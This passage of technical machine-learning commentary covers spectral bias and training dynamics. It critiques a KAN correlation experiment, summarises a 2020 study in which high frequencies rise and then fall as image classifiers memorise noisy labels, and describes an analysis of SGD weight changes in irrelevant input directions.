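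The experiment doesn't isolate correlation as the cause. The slow wave depends on the sum of the inputs, and the faster ones depend on a repeating pattern of differences. Both combinations are exact components of the cosine transform, so each wave depends on a single input after the transform. This makes the target easier for a KAN at any correlation. The target also changes with the correlation, because the sums and differences are rescaled to unit variance. With three inputs, this makes the faster waves oscillate about 2.4 times as rapidly with the inputs at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0.1.

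The forecast goes wrong here if one draws the sample inputs independently instead of taking real stretches of the series. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix give a quick warning, and computing the kernel on real stretches is a more direct check. To separate the two explanations, one could vary only the correlation and keep the target fixed as a function of the inputs.

### High frequencies that rise and then fall

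In *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020) found that high frequencies don't always keep accumulating once they appear, although a forecast of learning order may seem to imply that they do. They shuffled 10% of the training labels in three collections of images, then trained two kinds of image classifier on them for 1,000 epochs. At regular intervals, they measured the spectrum of the network's class scores along short, randomly oriented lines through 500 training images.

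Zhang and colleagues found that the share of high frequencies rose as networks memorised the wrong labels, then fell, although the networks still remembered those labels. The fall began at about the time the test error, which had been rising, started to fall again. The epochs at which the high-frequency share and the test error peaked were positively correlated across networks, datasets and noise levels. The researchers therefore suggest that the spectrum could indicate, without a test set, when the test error will improve again.

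They explained the reversal with a smaller experiment, in which a network had to separate points on two lines in three-dimensional space, with one point mislabelled. The output kept gaining high frequencies along the line containing that point, but it became smoother along a line leading away from the data after the network had memorised the wrong label. A random line through a photograph mostly leads away from the other photographs, so the measurements on the classifiers mainly showed this smoothing.

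The reversal can happen even if the kernel stays fixed. With a fixed kernel and small steps, each mode's error at the training points can only shrink, but the output between and around those points can rise and fall. A forecast for the training points therefore may not hold in the rest of the input space. Measuring the spectrum both along the data and away from it would show the difference, if training continues well after the network has fitted its training labels.

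Late in training, weight changes in input directions that don't affect the target can also make a network less accurate. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Dogan, 2026) analyses two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few input directions. At first, training changes the weights in all the irrelevant directions alike. Later it changes some more than others, in a way that depends on the target, which makes the network's output more variable and increases its error on new data. In simulations with a ReLU network, freezing the first-layer weights in the irrelevant directions gave better generalisation than training them. A very short training run could miss this effect because it is absent from the first updates, so comparing the frozen and fully trained networks on held-out data is a better check.
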